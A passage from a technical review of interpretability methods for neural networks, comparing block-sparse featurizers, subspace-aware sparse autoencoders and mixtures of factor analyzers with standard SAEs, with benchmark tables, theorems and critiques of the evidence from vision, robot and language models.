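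Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, repeated the test on similar data with the Grassmannian variant at b = 3, k = 4 and G = 256. They also grouped an SAE's latents after training by how they fire, a comparison that matters for the case against SAEs. In a second dataset, some features tended to occur together.

| Mean recovery R² | Fel and colleagues | Jerpelea and Ananthram, independent features | Jerpelea and Ananthram, correlated features |
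|---|---|---|---|
| Block-sparse featurizer | 0.93 to 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| SAE latents, grouped after training | – | 0.60 to 0.65 | 0.41 to 0.59 |
| SAE latents, ungrouped | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Blocks still score higher than a grouped SAE, but only by 0.12 on independent features, about a third of their lead over an ungrouped one. This suggests that much of the information missing from an SAE's individual latents is still in the dictionary, spread over several of them. On correlated features, the lead over the better grouping method grows to 0.18, because methods that group latents by their firing can merge two features that tend to occur together. The block-sparse score of 0.77 is lower than the original figures partly because some features were split between two blocks.

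### Reading a block

An SAE latent's activation is a single number that measures how strongly the latent fired, while a block's code z_g gives both a strength and a position. The strength is the code's length, ‖z_g‖, which can be drawn as a heatmap over an image just as for an SAE latent.

The position needs axes, and since the learned ones are arbitrary, Fel and colleagues choose new ones by principal component analysis (PCA). They collect the block's contributions D_g z_g over all the image patches where it fires, find the orthonormal directions along which the contributions are largest, and put these in the columns of a matrix V_g. The coordinates are

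u_g = V_gᵀ D_g z_g

The first entry of u_g has the most energy, the second the next most, and so on. In the paper's pictures, the first three entries set the red, green and blue values of each patch, so patches with similar colours lie close together in the block.

When points cover a circle evenly, both of its axes carry the same energy, so PCA's choice of axes is arbitrary. The formula also does not subtract the mean, so if all of a block's contributions point in roughly the same direction, the first coordinate mostly repeats the strength, and the position is in the later ones. With b = 16, three colours leave out most of the coordinates.

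In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun give examples from DINOv3, a vision model trained on images without labels. One block fires on arches in both viaducts and churches, and the colour changes steadily from the bottom of an arch to its top. Another runs from the wrist to the fingertips of hands that hold objects. To check a block that fires on cabbage and cauliflower, Fel and colleagues synthesised images that push the activation towards chosen points inside the block, and the images changed gradually from leaves to florets.

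These are selected examples. Smooth colours are also weaker evidence than they seem, because neighbouring patches tend to have similar activations, which a linear encoder maps to similar codes.

In *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)*, Chang and Krutsylo (2026) measured how often a block has a consistent meaning. They trained small dictionaries of 75 blocks on DINOv3 activations from 2,000 photographs. For each block, they split the six image regions with the strongest responses into three pairs. A language model then judged whether both regions in a pair showed the same specific type of object, part or material, without knowing which method had produced the block. A Vanilla featurizer with extra losses based on object labels scored 67.9%, and their own method scored 93.4%. Their method uses the same losses, but it starts each block from the main directions of one object category's patches and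 adjusts the loss weights during training.

So even with help from labels, about a third of the pairs from the Vanilla blocks shared no specific meaning. Seventy-five blocks are very few for the contents of ordinary photographs, so each block probably has to cover several things. A dictionary with thousands of blocks could score higher.

### Curve orientation in InceptionV1

The image classifier InceptionV1 has curve detectors, neurons that each fire for curves in a narrow range of orientations. Nick Cammarata and colleagues described these neurons in 2020, and Liv Gorton later found SAE latents that fill the gaps between their orientations. Both the neurons and the latents tile the circle of orientations. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with b = 16 on the same model and found one block that stays active at every orientation.

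They then presented synthetic curves at 1,800 orientations θ and recorded the block's contribution m(θ), which traces a closed loop as θ goes from 0° to 360°. Any such loop is a sum of Fourier modes:

m(θ) = m̄ + Σ_ω (p_ω cos ωθ + q_ω sin ωθ)

where p_ω and q_ω are vectors. Mode ω traces a loop that goes round ω times while the curve turns once. Its share of the variance is ‖p_ω‖² + ‖q_ω‖² divided by the total over all modes. The first mode identifies the full orientation, the second takes the same value for a curve and its 180° rotation, and the third repeats every 120°.

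A Fourier series can reproduce any loop, even one made of noise, so having several modes is not remarkable in itself. For a null baseline, Fel and colleagues kept the first mode of the network's response to the curves, replaced everything else with random noise of equal energy, and passed the result through the same block 200 times.

| Share of variance (%) | Mode 1 | Mode 2 | Mode 3 | Mode 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
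| Network's response, before the block | 43.6 | 25.9 | 16.8 | 7.4 |
| Block's contribution | 58.9 | 18.3 | 12.0 | 7.2 |
| Null baseline, after the block | 65.6 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The second and third modes are 470 and 314 times the baseline. The block did not create them either, because it is active at every orientation. Its code is therefore a linear function of the input (plus a constant), and a linear function cannot produce a mode that its input lacks.

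However, the baseline rules out only noise that varies independently from one orientation to the next, whereas a network's response changes smoothly as a curve turns. Evenly spaced detectors with identical bump-shaped responses would also produce several modes, and narrower bumps would put more power in the higher modes. The extra modes may therefore be another description of the narrow detectors already known. Still, Fel and colleagues use the second mode to explain an earlier puzzle, that some families of curve neurons repeat every 180° instead of every 360°.

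The three largest modes need six dimensions, so they fit in a block of size 16 but would not all fit in a block of size 3, the default in their work on DINOv3. This is the most careful of the case studies because it uses controlled stimuli and a baseline, but it covers only one block in one model.

### Classes and lighting in DINOv3

On DINOv3, Fel and colleagues looked for the single block that best detects each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. For every pair of class and block, they fit a direction inside the block by logistic regression and scored each image by the largest projection onto that direction among its 196 patches. They set the threshold that gave the best F1, a score that combines precision and recall, and kept the best block for each class. Blocks beat the SAE with b = 1 at every k tested, and the gap widened as b grew.

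Part of that advantage comes from the procedure, because the regression can choose any direction in a block's subspace, while a latent has only one direction and a sign. Larger blocks therefore have more freedom to fit the labels. At equal k, a block code also has b times as many active numbers. The result shows that class information is often concentrated in a single block, but not that the block's strength, as drawn in a heatmap, detects the class.

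Fel and colleagues also measured how smoothly the heatmaps vary across an image by adding up the differences between neighbouring patches for the eight strongest blocks or latents. With k = 64, maps from blocks of size 4 were about five times smoother than maps from the SAE. Some of this is expected, because taking a block's length can even out its coordinates, as it does the filter outputs in the energy model of complex cells. Linear probes on the full code, which predict a label from all blocks at once, did better at classification than probes on the raw activations. For segmentation and depth estimation, they did almost as well as probes on the raw activations.

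To find blocks that follow physical conditions instead of objects, Fel and colleagues rendered twelve 3D models under a simulated sun, changing its compass direction and height. They ranked the blocks by how closely their contributions varied with the lighting across all the models. Of the two blocks that stood out, one tracks how much sunlight reaches the object and the other tracks the amount of cast shadow. Both fire on every model. The length of the sunlight block follows the true brightness as the sun circles the object at each height.

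The renderer supplies a ground truth, which makes this better evidence than a gallery of natural images. But the two blocks were the best matches in a search of the whole dictionary, and that search used the same series of models that illustrates them. Fel and colleagues also write that an SAE would split lighting into many directions, one per region and intensity. The brightness result does not establish that, because it concerns the block's length, and a single direction can represent one number that rises and falls.

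### Steering

For Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), a text-to-image model, the evidence consists of pictures. Fel and colleagues trained a Grassmannian featurizer with b = 16, prompted SDXL for a pretzel, and held the pretzel block's contribution at a chosen value throughout four steps of image generation. They took the values from codes the block had produced on real inputs, and different values gave pretzels with different twists and braids.

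In a second experiment, Fel and colleagues fitted a Kohonen map to a block's codes. This is a flexible grid that training bends to follow a cloud of points while keeping neighbouring grid points close together. They generated one image per grid point for blocks that represent a hat, a man and a cup of coffee. Along the hat grid, the angle of the brim and the shape of the crown change gradually. They note that the grid's two axes have no meaning of their own. They argue that staying in the dense regions of a block keeps the images realistic, and they support this with the images themselves, without a realism score or a comparison with steering by SAE latents.

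*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) makes such a comparison for robots. It compares Vanilla featurizers of block size 3 with SAEs trained the same way on the same 52 million activations from MolmoAct2, a network that receives camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. The robot is told to pick up one of two objects, and the experimenters edit a few blocks or latents to make it reach for the other. They choose the edits by automated search on some episodes and apply them unchanged to new ones. The score compares the resulting shift in the planned movement with the shift from replacing the whole activation.

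| Where the edit applies | Blocks used | Score | SAE latents used | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word naming the object | 2.15 | 83.8% | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Camera image | 20.40 | 84.6% | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Position the robot reaches for | 1.00 | 99.7% | 1.00 | 98.2% |

Blocks need fewer edits than the SAE for the word and the image, but each block has three coordinates, so twenty blocks contain about 61 numbers, compared with 36 for the SAE. The SAE also transfers better to new scenes. For the reaching position, a single SAE latent does nearly as well as a block, so one direction seems to be enough.

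Blocks had the clearest advantage when the robot acted on the edited word for the whole task. It put the substituted object in the basket in 56 of 60 trials with blocks and 45 of 60 with SAE latents. The trials used only three pairs of objects, so it is uncertain how far the result extends to other objects. Edits to the image and to the reaching position were scored only on the first movement that the network planned.

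## Subspace latents for language models

Fel and colleagues suspected that a block-sparse featurizer would suit language poorly. In the same month, Dalili and Mahdavi trained a very similar design, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), on two language models, GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B. They call its blocks "groups". To justify the design, they prove two results about what a standard SAE does with a feature of several dimensions. The first generalizes the calculation with latents on a circle.

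### Covering a subspace with directions

Suppose a feature occupies a subspace of d dimensions, and consider only its values of strength t, which lie on a sphere of radius t in that subspace. An SAE has N directions and can spend at most k active latents on this feature. Dalili and Mahdavi ask how large N must be for every value to lie within a distance ε of the span of some k directions. If k is at least d, then d directions are enough, because they form a basis. If k is smaller than d,

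N ≥ C (t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span at most k dimensions, and the points of the sphere within ε of that span form a thin region whose area shrinks as (ε/t)^(d−k). On an ordinary sphere, one direction covers two small caps with area proportional to ε², and two directions cover a band around the equator with area proportional to ε. There are at most about N^k ways to choose k directions out of N, and together their regions must cover the feature. So N^k is at least a constant times (t/ε)^(d−k), and taking the k-th root gives the bound. Directions that point partly out of the subspace don't help, because projecting them into it only brings them closer to the feature.

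The exponent depends heavily on k. For a feature of six dimensions:

| Latents available for the feature | Exponent | Growth of the bound when ε is halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 32 times |
| 2 | 2 | 4 times |
| 3 | 1 | 2 times |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.15 times |
| 6 | – | none, since 6 directions are exact |

The theorem assumes that the feature fills a patch of the sphere, so it varies in every direction along the surface. Many features that motivate blocks vary in fewer directions. A ring with three harmonics spans six dimensions but is still a curve, so with one active latent per input, the number of directions it needs grows in proportion to t/ε rather than (t/ε)⁵. If a feature takes only seven values, one per weekday, seven directions cover it exactly.

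Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to activations that contain s features at once by replacing ε with ε + μst + η, where μ is the largest cosine between the subspaces of any two features and η bounds the noise. The extended bound is vacuous once μs reaches 1. In one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, which has ten active blocks, the largest cosine between a typical pair of blocks is 0.13, so μs would be at least 1.3.

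They also measured the effect on synthetic activations, each the sum of four features from a set of 256, with each feature having 1 to 16 dimensions. They counted how many TopK latents account for 90% of what the dictionary contributes to a feature's subspace, and how many SASA blocks cover 90% of that subspace.

| Dimensions of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 64 active: latents per feature | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
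| TopK, 32 active: latents per feature | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| TopK, 32 active: variance explained | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |
| SASA, 4 blocks of 8: blocks per feature | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| SASA, 4 blocks of 8: variance explained | 91.6% | 96.0% | 97.6% | 84.1% | 83.0% |

In most of the table, TopK does not tile and uses about two latents per dimension, the same number Michaud and colleagues found when the radius of a circle varied. The count jumps to 647 only for the largest features under the tighter limit, where reconstruction also fails. With the same 32 active numbers, SASA reconstructs the 16-dimensional features much better than TopK but the one-dimensional ones worse.

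Published SAEs also seem to be only moderately redundant. Dalili and Mahdavi clustered the latents of one SAE for GPT-2 and one for Mistral 7B by the similarity of their directions. The typical cluster had 2.2 latents (GPT-2) or 1.7 (Mistral) for each principal component needed to explain 80% of its variance. These SAEs therefore spread low-dimensional structure over several latents, but far fewer than the theorem permits for a single active latent.

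### The gain from an extra direction

The second result, that an L1 objective rewards a new direction inside a subspace the dictionary already spans, came up with the circle calculations. Dalili and Mahdavi also put a floor under the gain. Let c be the coordinates of the new direction in the existing orthonormal basis. Take any input whose coordinates in that basis all exceed λ in absolute value and have the same sign as c wherever c is non-zero. On such an input, the loss falls by at least

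(λ²/2)(‖c‖₁ − 1)²

and ‖c‖₁ is greater than 1 unless the new direction repeats or reverses a basis direction. For the diagonal of a plane with λ = 0.1, this guarantees a drop of only 0.0009.

The true gain can be much larger than the bound, which is computed with the old coefficients unchanged. For an input of length 1 on the diagonal, the loss is 0.131 with two basis directions and 0.095 with the diagonal direction alone, a reduction of 28%.

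A wide SAE has many spare latents, so Dalili and Mahdavi also consider a dictionary of fixed width that contains the right basis and uses its remaining latents for copies of basis directions. Rotating one copy towards the diagonal lowers the loss, however small the rotation. The dictionary is therefore not a local minimum, so we should not expect training with an L1 penalty to stop there.

### Blocks whose rank can shrink

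SASA processes an activation almost exactly as the Vanilla featurizer does. What it adds is a penalty in the training loss:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_g ‖D_g E_g‖_*

When block g is active, it applies the matrix D_g E_g to the activation. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which here measure how strongly the block passes on each of its dimensions. The penalty shrinks all the singular values and drives the smallest towards zero, as an L1 penalty does to latents. A block of size 6 could then keep only the two dimensions it needs for a plain ring, with none left over for an unrelated feature.

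In practice, blocks adapt only partly to the dimension of the features they match. Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA with blocks of size 10 on synthetic sums of features with one to eight dimensions. They define a block's effective rank as the smallest number of singular values whose squares add up to at least 90% of the total. The penalty lowered this rank from 8.1 to 7.9 for blocks that matched eight-dimensional features, and from 7.1 to 4.2 for blocks that matched one-dimensional ones, which is still about three dimensions more than needed. It also lowered explained variance from 98.3% to 97.2%.

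Francel's SMixAE (2026), the rival design that Fel and colleagues modified, uses a leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers in the code by a small factor instead of removing them. With a factor of 0.1, the code (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.06, 0.8), which moves the point from 127° to 94°. In the synthetic test with known manifolds, SMixAE as published broke the shapes apart or collapsed them. SASA already has both of the changes that improved SMixAE, so SASA with a weak nuclear-norm penalty should do about as well on that test as the Vanilla featurizer. However, the test doesn't involve a language model.

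### When a single block is optimal

Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the SASA loss favours keeping a feature in one block. They take a single feature whose activations are spread uniformly over the whole sphere of radius t in a subspace of d dimensions. The block size is at least d, and one block is active per input. If λ is positive and smaller than t²/d, every minimum of the expected loss sends almost all inputs to the same block, and that block's matrix is

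D_g E_g = (1 − λd/2t²) P

where P is the projection onto the feature's subspace. The block finds the right subspace and shortens every point in it by the same factor.

This is because splitting a feature does not reduce the number of dimensions each part needs. Suppose two blocks share a circle, each taking a pair of opposite quarters. Each pair still varies in both dimensions, so each block needs a rank-two matrix, and the loss includes a penalty for two such matrices instead of one. With t = 1 and λ = 0.1, the lowest loss is 0.19 for one block and 0.33 for these two.

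This result requires the nuclear norm penalty. If λ were zero, any number of blocks that each spanned the subspace could divide the inputs among themselves in any way and still reconstruct them exactly, with zero loss. Selecting by block removes the L1 penalty's incentive to split a feature but adds no incentive to keep it whole. This may partly explain why Jerpelea and Ananthram, who trained without such a penalty, found features split between two blocks.

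The penalty shrinks rare features more than common ones, because it applies in full to a block no matter how rarely the block is active. If a feature appears on a fraction p of inputs and its block represents no other feature, the same calculation gives a factor of 1 − λd/(2pt²). With t = 1, d = 2 and λ = 0.001, a feature on 1% of inputs loses a tenth of its length, and a feature on 0.1% of inputs disappears.

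The theorem describes the minimum of an expected loss, which training may not reach, and it assumes no superposition. When several features are present, the encoder also has to pick the right blocks, and Dalili and Mahdavi leave that problem open. The classical recovery guarantees are little help because the blocks overlap too much. Among the 500 most active blocks in one of their GPT-2 dictionaries, about 200 pairs have a largest cosine above 0.5, and at 0.5 the condition for block matching pursuit covers only one active block. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) proves a recovery result for a hybrid of an SAE and a variational autoencoder. That result is for data on a union of manifolds, where each point lies on one manifold rather than being a sum of points from several.

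### A matched comparison on GPT-2

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three kinds of SAE on layer 7 activations of GPT-2 Small, using the same 300 million tokens of web text. Every dictionary has 24,576 decoder directions and about 120 active numbers per token. SASA groups its directions into 4,096 blocks of size 6, of which 20 are active. The three SAEs are TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents to a whole batch, so some tokens can use more latents than others. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries, so the small inner ones have to reconstruct the activation on their own.

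| | TopK | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE score | 99.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| First-letter absorption, mean | 21.7% | 25.3% | 37.5% | 11.3% |
| First-letter absorption, full | 22.8% | 21.4% | 35.0% | 8.7% |
| Family absorption, mean | 52.7% | 55.2% | 46.4% | 23.9% |
| Family absorption, full | 25.0% | 29.6% | 25.2% | 10.9% |
| AutoInterp | 86.3% | 87.7% | 88.4% | 83.2% |

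The match is not perfect, because SASA trained with normalised activations and a learning-rate warm-up, while the SAEs had neither. Matryoshka SAEs are meant partly to reduce absorption, so their poor first-letter scores are surprising and may mean that the baselines could have performed better.

**Reconstruction.** The CE score measures how well GPT-2 predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the activation. A score of 100% means the cross-entropy loss is the same as with the original activation, and 0% means it is the same as with zeros. SASA scores 1.3 points below 100%, a shortfall three to four times as large as the SAEs'. The gap is larger when measured by how many active numbers each method needs. With half as many decoder directions, SASA with 120 active numbers scored 98.5%, slightly below a TopK SAE with 30 (98.7%). However, SASA selected only 20 blocks, while the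 SAE selected 30 latents.

Chanin and colleagues introduced the first-letter absorption benchmark. For each letter, one probe finds the few main latents that best predict whether a word starts with that letter, and a second probe finds a direction for the same property in the raw activation. Mean absorption is the fraction of the activation's component along that direction that other latents supply when the main latents supply too little. Full absorption is how often all the main latents are off while another latent supplies at least 40% of the component.

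Dalili and Mahdavi score SASA's individual coordinates here, which makes full absorption hard to compare. When a block is active, all six of its coordinates are almost certainly non-zero, so a coordinate for "starts with S" counts as on whenever anything else activates its block, even if its value is tiny. Mean absorption avoids some of this problem because it depends on how much each latent contributes, but SASA's advantage is less consistent on that measure. Across three dictionary widths and three sparsity levels, SASA had the lowest mean absorption in four of nine settings, and in two of those four the margin was smaller than the variation between training runs.

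**Family absorption.** The second test uses ten families of words: weekdays, months, countries, US cities, numbers, colours, compass directions, seasons, languages and animals. It applies the same definitions to a probe for family membership, but the unit is now a whole block for SASA and a single latent for an SAE. SASA has the lowest mean absorption at all nine combinations of width and sparsity, although its lead shrinks as more blocks become active. Its absorption is 5.5% against 32.0% for the best SAE with 60 active numbers, 23.9% against 46.4% with 120, and 45.7% against 54.3% with 240.

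A larger block has an advantage on this test even if it doesn't correspond to a feature. A single block as large as the whole activation would never be off, so nothing could absorb it, but it would be useless for interpretation. The results for different block sizes show how much of the gain comes from size. These dictionaries have 12,288 directions and 120 active numbers, and the first row is an ordinary TopK SAE.

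| Block size | Active units | CE score | Family absorption | Member prediction, 24 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | 99.5% | 49.7% | 84.4% |
| 2 | 60 | 99.0% | 51.4% | 92.4% |
| 4 | 30 | 98.8% | 36.0% | 95.7% |
| 6 | 20 | 98.5% | 25.5% | 95.7% |
| 8 | 15 | 98.4% | 5.1% | 91.4% |

Pairs of directions reduce the CE score by half a point and do not reduce family absorption. The gains start at block size 4. The 5.1% absorption for block size 8 is probably not typical, since with 240 active numbers the same block size gave 50.5%, worse than the 36.6% for size 6.

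**Member prediction.** A block that detects weekdays is more useful than a single latent if its code also identifies the day. Dalili and Mahdavi pick the units that best detect a family, then train a linear classifier on their codes to predict which member of the family is present. Each method may use at most six decoder directions, which is one block or up to six latents. On new examples, SASA's accuracy is 86.2%, compared with 68.9% for the best SAE, BatchTopK. With up to 24 directions, the accuracies are 94.8% and 86.7%. One SASA block therefore predicts the member about as accurately as 24 SAE latents.

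This is the strongest result in favour of blocks, but the selection rule disadvantages SAEs. A unit qualifies only if it fires on at least half of the family's examples. If an SAE has one latent per weekday, each fires on roughly a seventh of the examples, so none qualifies, although the seven together would identify the day perfectly. The test therefore measures whether the units that detect a family also distinguish its members, not how much an SAE's whole code reveals about the member.

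### Why blocks score lower on automatic explanations

In the AutoInterp test, a language model reads examples that activate a unit and writes a short explanation. It then uses the explanation to predict which new texts activate the unit. A block's activity is the length of its contribution to the reconstruction. SASA scores 83.2%, three to five points below the SAEs.

Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one description may not capture a block that combines several related values. For example, one of their GPT-2 blocks responds to days, months, years and seasons, with the codes for each category in a separate region of the block. The five texts that activate it most strongly all contain a weekday. An explainer that saw mainly such texts would probably write "weekdays" and then wrongly predict that the block does not activate for "1997" or "summer". A second block, which responds to sports, championships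 and awards, would raise the same difficulty. For such blocks, a low score reflects the format of the test, which uses one sentence to describe a single number and ignores the code's position inside the block.

A low score could also mean that a block contains unrelated features. This can happen when the block has spare dimensions, or when codes are signed, since opposite points then have codes of the same length. AutoInterp cannot distinguish these cases from the first one. Explaining each region of a block separately would help, because the regions of a block for one family should have related descriptions.

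The temporal block may represent several features. Weekdays and months could each form a ring that takes up two dimensions, and a block of size 6 has room for both. Dalili and Mahdavi ran PCA on GPT-2's activations for prompts with temporal words and needed 14 components to explain 90% of the variance, although some of that variance presumably comes from the surrounding sentences. For geographical words, they needed 33. Families this broad do not fit in one block of size 6, and which parts share a block depends on training.

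The calendar order inside that block is less certain than the separation of categories. To show the order, Dalili and Mahdavi average the block's codes for each month and fit a linear map that takes the twelve averages as close as possible to twelve evenly spaced points on a circle, in calendar order. With six coordinates and twelve points, such a fit would explain about half of the variance even if the averages were random. Their example from Mistral 7B, in which one block covers the ring of months, is better evidence because PCA finds the ring without using the calendar.

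### Month and weekday interventions in Mistral 7B

The tests so far show what a block's code contains, but not whether the language model uses it. Dalili and Mahdavi therefore edited activations inside Mistral 7B. Their SASA for layer 8 has 4,096 blocks of size 8, with ten active on average. For months and for weekdays, they chose the block whose length best separates the names from other words.

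Each prompt repeats a sentence and stops before the weekday or month name, as in "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". Without any edit, Mistral gives weekday names a total probability of 90.0% in the weekday prompts and month names 86.1% in the month prompts. The first experiment removes the part of the activation at the earlier name that lies in the block's eight-dimensional subspace.

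| Part removed from the activation | Probability of month names | Probability of weekday names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Subspace of the chosen block | 40.9% | 45.2% |
| Subspace of the second-best block for the same concept | 85.9% | 88.1% |
| Subspace of the block for the other concept | 84.7% | 88.9% |
| Random eight-dimensional subspace | 86.1% | 90.0% |
| Random vector as long as the removed part | 86.2% | 89.7% |

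The last control matters most because it rules out the size of the edit as the reason the prediction changed. The block's subspace contains information that Mistral uses to repeat the name. But about half of the probability remains, so the model can still recover the name, or at least its category, from something outside the subspace.

The second experiment replaces the earlier name with an unrelated noun such as "lamp" and adds a vector to the activation at that noun. The vector is the block's average contribution at month or weekday names in four other sentence templates.

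| Strength of the added vector | Month names, chosen block | Month names, highest control | Weekday names, chosen block | Weekday names, highest control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% | 5.6% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 1 | 34.6% | 8.3% | 52.0% | 12.0% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 7.2% | 80.1% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 83.0% | 15.3% | 81.7% | 15.5% |

The controls are the same kinds of block as before, plus random directions, and all vectors have equal length. The effect also holds in month sentences such as "The event happened in". There, the weekday vector at strength 2 raises the probability of weekday names from 0.1% to 43.4%, even though weekday names do not normally follow "in".

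These careful experiments do not test what distinguishes a block from a direction. The score adds up the probabilities of all the names in a family, so it would not change if Mistral switched from Monday to Thursday. The added vector is also a single direction. Averaging points around a ring cancels most of their positions and leaves what they share, which is roughly "this is a month". An SAE latent with that direction might work just as well, but the experiments include no SAE for comparison. In the robot experiments, one latent did almost as well as a block where one direction was enough.

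A more informative experiment would move the activation from one day's position to another's inside the block and check whether Mistral's prediction changes to the corresponding day. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that finding a subspace does not give interpretable coordinates within it, and they say their next step is to recover such coordinates and steer with them.

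## Mixtures of local linear models

Block dictionaries represent an activation as a sum of points from several subspaces through the origin. The mixture of factor analyzers, an older statistical method, represents it by a region of activation space and a position inside that region.

### Factor analysis

Factor analysis explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden quantities, called factors. For example, a pupil's marks in ten subjects might mostly reflect two or three abilities. For an activation x of d numbers, the model is

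x = μ + Wz + ε

where μ is the mean, z contains b factors and each of the b columns of W is a direction in activation space. The factors are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. The noise ε is independent across the coordinates of x, with variances in a diagonal matrix Ψ. The covariance of x is then WWᵀ + Ψ, so all correlation between coordinates has to come from W. Given an activation, the expected factors are

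ẑ = (I + WᵀΨ⁻¹W)⁻¹ WᵀΨ⁻¹ (x − μ)

This amounts to a projection with some shrinkage. If W has a single direction of length 1 and the noise variance is 0.25 in every coordinate, Wẑ is 0.8 times the projection of x − μ onto that direction. As in a block, rotating the factors changes nothing, so only the subspace spanned by W is meaningful.

PCA also finds a subspace, but it does not define a probability density. Any point on a PCA plane fits it perfectly, however far the point is from the mean. That would be a problem when several planes could account for the same point, because a plane whose mean is far away would still fit perfectly if it passed through the point. Factor analysis assigns lower probability to points farther from the mean along the plane.

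### Many analyzers with different centres

Ghahramani and Hinton (1996), in *The EM Algorithm for Mixtures of Factor Analyzers*, combined G analyzers, each with its own centre μ_g and directions W_g. They let all of them share one noise matrix Ψ. The model generates a point by picking one region, with probability s_g for region g, and then drawing from that region's Gaussian. To encode an activation, one computes how probable each region is as its source. Bayes' theorem gives this probability, known as the responsibility:

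ρ_g(x) = s_g N(x; μ_g, C_g) / Σ_h s_h N(x; μ_h, C_h), with C_g = W_g W_gᵀ + Ψ

Responsibilities are non-negative and sum to 1. The reconstruction is an average of the regions' own reconstructions, weighted by responsibility:

x̂ = Σ_g ρ_g(x) (μ_g + W_g ẑ_g)

The low rank keeps the model small enough to use in high dimensions. Activations in Llama 3.1 8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a full covariance matrix has 8.4 million free entries per region, while ten directions take 40,960 numbers.

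Ghahramani and Hinton fit the model with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between two steps. The first computes the responsibilities and expected factors under the current parameters, and the second solves linear equations for the parameters that best fit those values. The modeller still has to choose G and b, and Ghahramani and Hinton suggest doing this by comparing the likelihood of held-out data. Ghahramani and Beal, in *Variational Inference for Bayesian Mixtures of Factor Analysers*, later gave an algorithm that infers both, including a separate number of factors for each region.

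### Flat pieces on a circle

A mixture with G regions of one direction each approximates the unit circle with G straight lines, each parallel to the chord of its arc. If each line lies halfway between the chord and the top of the arc, the largest error is (1 − cos(π/G))/2.

| Units on the circle | Worst error, one direction through the origin | Worst error, one line with its own centre |
|---|---|---|
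| 3 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.15 |
| 12 | 0.26 | 0.017 |
| 24 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

Both codes consist of a label and one number, but the error of the lines falls as 1/G². The lines need 16 regions to bring the error below 0.01, whereas single directions need 315 latents. Where two arcs meet, each region has a responsibility of about ½, and averaging their reconstructions is harmless because they are nearly the same point.

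The lines lie at a fixed distance from the origin, so a feature whose strength varies needs a second direction in each region. But a single region with two directions, centred at the origin, can reconstruct the whole plane. Training would not stop at that solution, because the objective is likelihood, and a single Gaussian over the plane has its highest density in the middle of the circle, where there are no points. Its average log density on the unit circle is −2.1, while twelve narrow regions reach at least 1.2. Training therefore favours cutting a curve into pieces, even when one region would reconstruct it, until each piece is about as long as the width of the noise.

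### Regions in Llama and Gemma

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, applied the method to the language models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They took activations from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to, at layers about one third and two thirds of the way through each model. For each of these four layers, they trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations. They gave each region ten directions as a compromise between capturing local variation and keeping training manageable.

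They set the initial centres by K-means, which repeatedly assigns each activation to its nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its activations. They then trained all parameters together by gradient descent on the negative log-likelihood. Mixtures with initial centres drawn from a normal distribution often converged to poor solutions with the centres bunched together. Mixtures that started with random activations as centres converged quickly, but to a lower likelihood than with K-means.

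Shafran and colleagues sort the resulting regions into broad and narrow ones. A broad region in Llama covers film and television genres, and its directions separate fantasy, sitcoms and detective stories. A narrow region contains the token "National" in different contexts, and its directions separate sports leagues, committees and registers of historic places. They had GPT-5-mini label a sample of regions, using 25 likely contexts for each. It also labelled both ends of each direction as semantic (related to content) or syntactic (related to form, such as capital letters and punctuation).

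Most of Llama's regions are broad even when there are 32,000, while Gemma's become mostly narrow as the number grows. Directions are more often semantic in broad regions and syntactic in narrow ones. The region labels are probably reliable, since three people and GPT-5-mini agreed on all 29 regions they checked. The direction labels are less reliable because human annotators agreed only weakly with one another (Cohen's κ of 0.29, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

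Related regions tend to lie close together. For 670 regions from the 8,000-region mixtures, a language model judged whether each region's three nearest neighbours shared its theme. At least one did in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. The rate for randomly chosen regions would be a useful baseline. In Llama, separate regions for happiness, surprise and other emotions form one neighbourhood. This tiling, which the circle calculation predicts, weakens one argument for the method. Shafran and colleagues criticise SAEs for scattering a concept over many directions that someone must regroup afterwards, but their own regions also need regrouping. The distances between centres offer a natural way to do it.

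### Comparison with SAE decompositions

An SAE reconstructs an activation from many latents, whereas the mixture uses essentially two parts, a centre and an offset inside the region. Shafran and colleagues measured how much of each decomposition a person can interpret by dividing the summed lengths of the parts judged interpretable by the summed lengths of all parts. On 50 activations per method, the mixture scored 0.96 and the SAEs 0.29.

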